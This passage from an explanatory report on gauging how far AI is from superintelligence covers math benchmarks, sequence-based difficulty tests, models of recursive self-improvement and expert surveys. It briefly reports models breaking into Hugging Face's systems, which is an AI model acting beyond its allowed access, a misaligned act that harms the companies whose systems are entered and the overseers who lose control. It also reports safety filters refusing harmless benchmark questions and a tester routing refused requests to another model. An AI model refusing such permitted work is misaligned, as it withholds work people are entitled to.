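| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 |

The last row comes from the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The computing for the five solutions in the row above cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for Astra's standard run.

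One of the five is a problem that Erdős traced back to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be in a set of n numbers, and conjectured that it can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The largest members of these two sets are 50% and 44% of 2⁴, and mathematicians had reached about 22% with bigger sets. Astra proved that there is no such limit. It also proved this during the standard run, but that cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it there.

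A score of 3% probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

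### Claims from the AI companies

The most famous results have come from the companies themselves, under looser conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents. Many people consider the result credible, but it has not yet been formally recognized.

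People also dispute how much of the Navier–Stokes idea came from the AI. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI had followed the same route that he and Levent Alpöge were already taking with the help of AI tools. Some critics accuse the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its models, which OpenAI strongly denies. The dispute matters a good deal for judging the model's ability from the proof, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

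On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include solutions to many of the 68 Erdős problems. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, according to TNW.

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is another Millennium problem. If true, it limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Among the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that Alpöge released only Lean code, because a prose version had come to more than 250,000 pages. He says he steered the work towards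 the right setting, and that Claude supplied the decisive step and "far outpaced" him near the end.

Freedom Bunker wrote on the day of the announcement that no outside mathematician had vouched for the proof. But a day later, Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had verified it on his own computer and knew of at least three other mathematicians who had done the same.

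A Lean proof needs two kinds of checking, which is part of the confusion. A computer can confirm that the code proves the theorem stated at its end. Number theorists then have to confirm that this theorem, with all its definitions, is the Riemann hypothesis. For the Erdős problems, people settled the statements before the models started, and the checking program rejects a proof of anything else. Alpöge, however, supplied the statement along with the proof. A mistake in the statement should be much easier to find than a gap in 250,000 pages, so the claim could become fairly secure within weeks. The prize will take longer, because the institute requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

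### What a solved problem shows

Solving an open problem shows that a system can do something nobody had done before, which no ordinary exam can show. It doesn't prove that people couldn't have done it, since many problems are open because few people have tried them. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as "open", had used the word to mean that he personally didn't know of a solution.

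The Riemann hypothesis is different, because many of the best mathematicians have worked on it for more than a century and a half. If the proof holds, it may come closer than any earlier result to meeting Genewein and colleagues' standard, under which a superintelligence outperforms a whole field of experts. But the team included a professional number theorist, so the proof would be a success for a person working with AI, and on only one problem.

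The successes show little about how broad the models' abilities are, partly because companies choose what to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". If OpenAI's model produced 722 good manuscripts from a thousand attempts, it is far more capable than if it needed a million attempts.

The Erdős benchmark avoids this by fixing its list of problems in advance, and its results are very uneven. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. Epoch AI also gave Astra between two and five complete attempts at each of 56 other problems, and it solved none of them. Someone who saw only the five successes would greatly overestimate Astra's chance of solving the next problem.

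The difficulty of an unsolved problem is also unknown, so the count of solved problems can't serve as a scale. The 51 problems left at the end of October may be solved within a year or remain open for a century. Seven of the original 68 concern a kind of number set called a Sidon set. One new idea might settle all seven, though Bloom would be surprised if it did. The count would then rise from 17 to 24 because of a single advance.

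### How C-test ONE measures difficulty

In the autumn of 2026, Hernández-Orallo published C-test ONE, an attempt to provide that scale. It uses inverse problems, in which the test-taker sees a result and has to work out what produced it, such as finding the factors of 8,051 or working out a sequence's rule in order to continue it. The examiner starts with the factors or the rule, so a weak examiner can set questions for a much stronger system.

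A sequence question is fair only if it has one defensible answer. The series a, b, b, c, c has two. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, and d if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice. Both rules are short and fit the series, so Hernández-Orallo rejects the question. Showing more letters would rule out one of the rules.

He measures difficulty with a quantity called Kt, which the mathematician Leonid Levin introduced in 1973:

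Kt = length of the shortest description in bits + log₂(running time)

More exactly, Kt is the lowest total that any working description achieves, since a slightly longer one may run much faster. The formula comes from blind search. About a million descriptions are possible with 20 bits. If the right one takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps to run, trying them all for that long takes about a billion (2³⁰) steps, and Kt is 20 + 10 = 30. Each additional bit doubles the number of steps in the search. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which the Legg-Hutter score uses, Kt is computable, although in practice testers can only find an upper bound for it.

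The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Hernández-Orallo's original test of 1998 used programs for a very simple imaginary computer. The new test uses a small language model, Qwen3-14B, as its reference machine, and the descriptions are phrases in ordinary English. A word takes fewer bits if the model gives it a higher probability. A word with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The running time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes before it finishes its answer.

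The test works in four steps:

1. Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule and produces a sequence from it. If repeated runs disagree, the question is dropped.
2. Gemini looks for rival rules that fit the visible part of the sequence but continue it differently. If a rival costs about as few bits as the real rule, the test shows more of the sequence.
3. Qwen3-14B tries to continue the sequence with various hints, or none. The cheapest hint that works, plus the logarithm of the running time, gives the difficulty.
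4. The models under test see the sequence without any hint and have to give the next five terms.

Of 151 questions, 107 survived the first step, 71 the second and 51 the third.

### A question worth 41.8 bits

One of Hernández-Orallo's 51 questions begins like this:

1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday, …

The sequence takes terms in turn from the Michelin star ratings for restaurants, the basic tastes and the days of the week. Its 13 visible terms include two more tastes, salty and bitter, and end at the second "2 stars". The next five terms are umami, Friday, 3 stars, sweet and Saturday.

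Qwen3-14B failed without a hint because it went back to "sweet" after "bitter". The hint "basic tastes", which takes 30.8 bits, didn't help. The hint "5 basic tastes", which takes 31.6 bits, worked because the number showed that a taste was missing. Qwen used 1,184 tokens, and log₂ of 1,184 is 10.2, so the difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits.

The twelve models tested had three attempts each, and 14 of the 36 attempts were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were right every time. The most common wrong answer was the one Qwen had given, with "sweet" in place of "umami".

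One could dispute that "sweet" is wrong, because many people learned at school that there are four basic tastes, and the visible terms show exactly four. The test rules out this answer because every rival rule that Gemini generated takes at least 165 bits to state in full, compared with 131.5 for the shortest version of the real rule. A person might still find the four-taste rule at least as natural, so whether only one answer is defensible depends on how Qwen measures simplicity.

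### Results of C-test ONE

The measure of difficulty predicts the models' success quite well. The rank correlation between a question's difficulty and the twelve models' success on it was −0.79, where −1 would mean that every harder question had a lower success rate. Counting the characters in the original rule gives −0.68, so the theory improves the prediction only modestly. It helped more on the harder half of the questions, where the correlations for the six strongest models were −0.48 with the theory's measure and −0.31 with the character count.

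Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty, in bits, at which it succeeds half the time. Models with higher ability also tended to have higher ECI scores, with a rank correlation of +0.76 across the ten models that have both measures.

The most important result for superintelligence is that the test includes questions too hard for current models. According to the fitted curve, the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, falls below one in three at 190 bits, and the hardest question is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a "supra-intelligence window". Questions in this range could rank future systems much stronger than Sol, and their difficulties were known before any model could answer most of them.

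But the window contains only ten questions, and Sol solved two of them in most of its attempts, so its true success rate there could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Safety filters also caused the ordinary versions of the Anthropic models to refuse at least once on eight of the ten questions, perhaps because strange sequences resemble attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model, so their scores partly reflect that model's answers. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

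Hernández-Orallo argues that the bits form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, unlike the ECI. As evidence, he repeated the analysis with two other small models as reference machines. The abilities measured with the different machines were nearly proportional to each other, like lengths in feet and metres, and the models' ranking hardly changed. This partly answers the objection that any reference machine is arbitrary, though the three machines are fairly similar and learned from much the same human culture.

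A true zero would remove one obstacle to measuring the distance to superintelligence, but nobody has decided how many bits a superintelligence should manage. It is also unclear what a high score would mean outside the test. A rule can be long because it is profound or because it combines many arbitrary steps. One of the questions reverses the name of each month, keeps the first three letters and adds the month's number, which gives yra1, yra2, hcr3. A system that could undo forty such steps would be superhuman at that task, but the skill might not be one that people need.

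*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) made a related criticism of the original C-test, that the test-taker only observes a sequence and never acts. This is still true of the new version. Hernández-Orallo suggests using small games next and measuring the difficulty of winning them in the same way.

### SuperARC

SuperARC, a test for artificial superintelligence that Alberto Hernández-Espinosa, Hector Zenil and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, also uses sequences of increasing complexity. According to Hernández-Orallo, its central idea is that compression is comprehension. A system that understands the string 0101010101010101 can describe it as "01 eight times", while one that doesn't can only copy it out. SuperARC consists mostly of strings of zeros and ones, to exclude anything a model may have learned about human culture. The main finding is that language models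 usually answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

Hernández-Orallo finds that result unsurprising, and he has three objections to the test. Its questions come from a fixed collection, so they could end up in training data. It does not check for other plausible continuations, so a model could lose marks for a reasonable answer. And he considers shared knowledge a proper part of intelligence, whereas SuperARC treats it as contamination.

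He designed the competing test, so the other side should be considered too. The question about tastes requires knowing that umami is the fifth, which is closer to general knowledge than to reasoning. Binary strings avoid this problem, and they also seem fairer for comparing systems from different cultures, or machines that didn't learn from human text at all. The objection about rival continuations is harder to answer, because a short string of zeros and ones fits many rules, and a test that accepts only one of them may penalise a system that has found a better one.

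### Skills without a cheap check

All these tests need a result that someone can get quickly and trust, such as a win, a changed opinion, a verified proof or the next five terms of a sequence. Much of the mental work that Bostrom's definition covers produces no such result.

A finance minister choosing between two tax reforms can carry out only one. Its effects take years to appear and are mixed with those of other events, and nobody sees what the other reform would have done. Even if the outcomes were clear, luck would make differences in skill hard to detect. If one adviser makes the right choice 60% of the time and another 55%, a tester would need about 1,500 decisions from each to tell them apart reliably by the usual statistical standards, and no government faces that many comparable choices.

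Forecasting is a partial exception. A tester can ask hundreds of questions about the next few months and then check the forecasts against what happened, so even a forecaster better than every human could be scored fairly. This would test one part of judgement, but it wouldn't show whether the forecaster knows which events matter or what to do about them.

The ability to choose what to work on is just as hard to grade. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, though finding the right question is the harder part of much of mathematics. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, and it often took decades to see which questions were good.

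When an answer can't be checked easily, evaluators usually rely on a panel of experts. This can work, but it is slow even in mathematics. In the second round of a project called First Proof, 30 referees reviewed 39 AI solutions to ten research problems, with two or three referees for each solution. Those referees could follow the arguments, but a strategy beyond human ability might look wrong to everyone on a panel, as a strong chess move often looks wrong to a weak player.

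The persuasion study gives another reason to be careful with human judges. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims, and those claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. If a panel gives top marks to an economic plan written by a highly persuasive model, the marks may mostly reflect the model's skill at persuasion rather than the quality of the plan.

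## Why distance in ability is not distance in time

Even an exact measurement of how far current models are from superintelligence wouldn't show how long it will take to get there, because the pace of progress could change. A large gap could close within a few years if AI systems take over the research that improves them, while a stall in progress could leave even a small gap open for decades.

Some researchers therefore pay less attention to test scores than to how much AI research is done by AI systems and how much they speed it up. Public benchmarks can't measure this, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that evidence as patchy and almost entirely voluntary. It warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect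 or rule out in advance.

### From automated research to superintelligence

The case for a fast finish is a more careful version of Good's argument:

1. AI research is mostly mental work that people do on computers.
2. AI models can take over that work.
3. As AI improves, further improvements become harder to find, but not so much harder that the extra research effort can't make up for it.
4. AI progress will therefore speed up, even if companies hire nobody and buy no more chips.

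Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but this claim skips step 3. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that even complete automation of research isn't enough if new ideas become harder to find too quickly. They call the outcome in step 4 a "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time.

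Step 1 is only partly true, because AI research also depends on experiments, which take computing time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and about 90% for experiments. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, many of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

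### A model with one number

Step 3 depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles, a number researchers often call r.

Suppose AI systems already do all the research, on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements come first, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one:

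time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research and therefore twice as long. If r is 1, it takes twice as much research and therefore the same amount of time.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
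|---|---|---|---|
| first | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| **All five** | **2.8 years** | **5 years** | **31 years** |

By the same formula, a gap of ten doublings closes in 40 months if r is 2, while a gap of three doublings takes 84 months if r is 0.5.

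If r stayed at 2, efficiency would double infinitely many times in about 41 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point. Genewein and colleagues expect such growth to level off into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows where. It might level off after efficiency has risen tenfold or a millionfold. The model also counts doublings of efficiency rather than steps in ability, and nobody knows how many doublings separate today's models from a superintelligence.

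*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. Suppose each generation of models makes research 50% faster than the one before. After four generations, research runs about five times as fast. This takes two years if each generation needs six months to train, test and put to work, but eight years if each generation needs two years.

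### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Recursive self-improvement is only one of four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe. Several could operate at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

| Route | How it could lead to ASI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | companies keep adding computing, data and model size | whether more of the same brings new abilities or diminishing returns |
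| New paradigm | a different kind of model or training replaces today's | nobody can predict breakthroughs |
| Collectives | many AGI systems divide up work, as a company or a market does | researchers understand such group effects poorly |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems speed up AI research | progress might explode, fizzle out or do anything in between |

Scaling is the only route with enough history to extrapolate. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of it. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing by 10 billion, but ability may not grow in proportion. If each further step in ability needs ten times as much computing as the last, ten years would bring only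 ten steps.

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI can improve itself. It can write better code and design better chips, which they compare to genetic evolution. It can produce proofs, tools and training data that later systems learn from, much as people build on their culture. And groups of AI systems can specialise, which frees resources for further growth. Human genes change slowly, so most of our recent progress has come from culture and cooperation, but engineers or AI systems can rewrite an AI's design in days.

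### What could slow progress down

All four routes could run into obstacles. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies will run out of high-quality text later this decade, but they leave open whether this will slow progress. Models trained carelessly on their own output get worse, although simulations and practice on tasks with checkable answers could provide new data. Money, chips and electricity may also run short, unless AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion.

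Other obstacles concern the research itself. Neural networks may turn out to be the wrong kind of system for AGI. Models that learn from human concepts may be poor at inventing new ones. Discoveries may become harder to make as the field matures, which would lower r. The lack of good tests above human level could also slow AI down, as well as making it hard to measure, because a system can't reliably improve itself if nobody can tell which changes are improvements.

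Much of this work also has to wait for physical processes. An AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but a factory still has to make it. Even research done entirely on computers may need larger and larger experiments, and faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

Companies and governments can also slow AI down on purpose, and some of this has already happened. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. But competition pushes companies and countries to move faster.

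Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an acceleration could stop early. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts the computing that process needs by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency doesn't quite double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI also learned to improve the other process, a pattern they call a "growth spurt".

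An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI research needs only the abilities that help to improve AI, and Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in those abilities is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy. It would probably extend to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. A system could then improve quickly in these fields but slowly at diplomacy, which would leave it short of superintelligence.

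### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

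IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

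By August, Claude had reached AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

These figures describe who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, all the work would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The AL3 work would add to the speed-up, but the index doesn't show by how much. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that letting AI evaluate AI's work is risky. A rater that overestimated Claude by one level could label a lot of AL3 work as AL4, so outside evaluators would need to check a sample by hand.

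The parts of a project that people still do can limit how much AI speeds up the whole. If writing code takes 60% of a project's time and reviewing it takes 40%, an AI that writes code instantly makes the project only 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Human code review has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

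OpenAI uses milestones instead of an index. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

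An independent test suggests that carrying out research is easier for AI than judging it. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

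Anthropic's own evidence on judgement is more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 won half of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project, so this finding and the less favourable one may both be right.

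### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. That would be the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if AI did all the research. Because it doesn't, they also have to estimate how much a better model helps researchers.

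Epoch AI's index of model ability, the ECI, rises by about 4.5 points when algorithmic efficiency doubles. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was uncertain. Anthropic employees later said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

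Even 9% may be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI speeds up the employees' work by a factor of only about 1.55, which would make the gain less than 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and add that research needs more than labour.

But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If productivity had doubled during the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining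 acceleration in the near future. Their conclusion that this acceleration hasn't started is reasonable for September 2026, but it depends on numbers that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Evidence of a twofold acceleration

METR has since studied the speed of progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusually deep access to the company. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

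This matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet the threshold, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. In an early November filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

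The estimate seems to have risen quickly. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier. A later system card gave about 1.7, and the figure rose to about 1.9 once METR included more of Anthropic's unreleased models.

The assessment calls for caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Saying that the rate of progress on the ECI doubled means assuming that its points are equal steps. The assessment also covers only one company, which may have gained on its rivals for reasons specific to it.

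The range of estimates for the pace of progress matters as much to the distance in time as the central estimate does. Suppose superintelligence were four years away at the old pace, though nobody knows whether that figure should be four years or forty. It would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years at twice the pace, and 16 months at three times the pace.

Doubling the pace of research isn't necessarily a self-sustaining acceleration either. AI might make research twice as fast and then speed it up no further, because the remaining work needs people or experiments. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to thezvi, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check how strong this finding is.

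Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In the simple model, this would require r to stay above 1 until superintelligence is reached, despite any data shortages and slow experiments along the way. One measurement of a faster pace at one company can't establish that r would stay that high.

### Forecasts of an explosion and an objection

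The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over programming first, then AI research as a whole, and reaches superintelligence soon afterwards. According to thezvi, a twofold speed-up by October 2026 is several months ahead of the scenario. That supports the early stages, in which AI helps with work that people direct, but is much weaker evidence for the later ones, in which AI has to choose research directions and improve at everything else.

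In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, they noted that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. This would be a large step beyond OpenAI's research intern, which handles tasks of a few days, but the forecast is about research rather than superintelligence.

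The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he argues that the results of OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks are flat. The ECI scores of released models lend his view some support, since they have risen hardly any faster since GPT-5 than before it.

Naam wrote before METR published its assessment. In reply to this kind of argument, thezvi says the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. This is a fair answer about Anthropic's pace, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's models would stop improving at research tasks while AI was speeding up research. AI may help mainly by doing the engineering, which would fit the results of Kirgis and colleagues. If so, the speed-up could be real and still end once little engineering was left to automate.

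To find out, outsiders would need to know how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, and how much more research they get from each new model. Cunningham and colleagues looked for the spending figures and found almost none. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research computing that goes to AI programming grew 100-fold in six months, but not the starting share. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would mean much less than one from 0.5% to 50%.

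## What experts say and how much their answers depend on the question

No measurement settles how far off superintelligence is, so journalists and politicians often turn to experts' predictions. Experts can consider evidence that no index covers, such as how hard it was to find the latest improvement. But most surveys are about when AI will reach human level rather than when it will far surpass people, and rewording that question has shifted the answer by decades.

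### The step from human level to superintelligence

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence directly in an online questionnaire sent to about 550 people between November 2012 and mid-2013. The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

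For the next question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated how likely it was that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years.

By saying "every human", this wording makes it clearer than Bostrom's definition does which humans the machine must beat. But "most professions" is a much lower standard than his "virtually all domains", and "greatly" is still not quantified.

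Saying that these experts expected superintelligence by 2070 would overstate their confidence. Someone who gave exactly the median answers would see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and, if it came, a 75% chance of superintelligence within the next 30 years. Multiplying the two gives a 37.5% chance of reaching superintelligence by 2070 this way. HLMI might also arrive after 2040 and lead to superintelligence quickly, which would raise that figure, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

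The overall medians also depend on who replied.

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
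| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

People at the AGI conferences, who had chosen to work on general intelligence or its effects, made up 42% of respondents and were the most confident. The most-cited authors gave superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI a 50% chance. If more of them had replied, the overall figure would probably have been below 75%.

The survey's medians leave out some of the strongest sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused to fill in what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom also excluded the 28 people who answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely. Counting those answers as very late dates would push the median for that question well beyond 2075.

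### Every task and every occupation

The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. AI Impacts also uses the term HLMI, but with a much more demanding definition, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

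A machine that met this standard would surpass human workers at everything they do, so it would come close to Zuckerberg's definition of superintelligence. It would not necessarily meet Bostrom's, because it might be only slightly better than people. The standard also includes physical work, so a system could be far ahead of every scientist and lawyer and still not meet it because people were better at repairing roofs. In that case, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would arrive before HLMI. Superintelligence could therefore come before or after HLMI.

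The surveys also ask when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. The dates experts give for this have never been close to the dates they give for machines outperforming people at every task. The two should be nearly the same, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too.

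| Survey taken | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 results come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the newest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, almost two years after collecting the answers. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, although the different definitions and questions may contribute.

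*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. This explanation doesn't fit the survey question, because respondents were asked when occupations would become *automatable*, which could happen without machines replacing a single worker. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, though.

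The gap probably doesn't arise because one group of researchers is more optimistic than the other. AI Impacts gives each participant a random selection of the questions, so the researchers asked about tasks should be much like those asked about occupations.

The two sets of questions differ in other ways. Only the HLMI questions include an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so anyone who expects a war or a ban on AI research might give a later date for occupations. The occupation questions also begin with particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before asking about all occupations. A computer scientist asked about "every task" may think of coding and translation, but is more likely to think of nurses, priests and diplomats after seeing a list of occupations.

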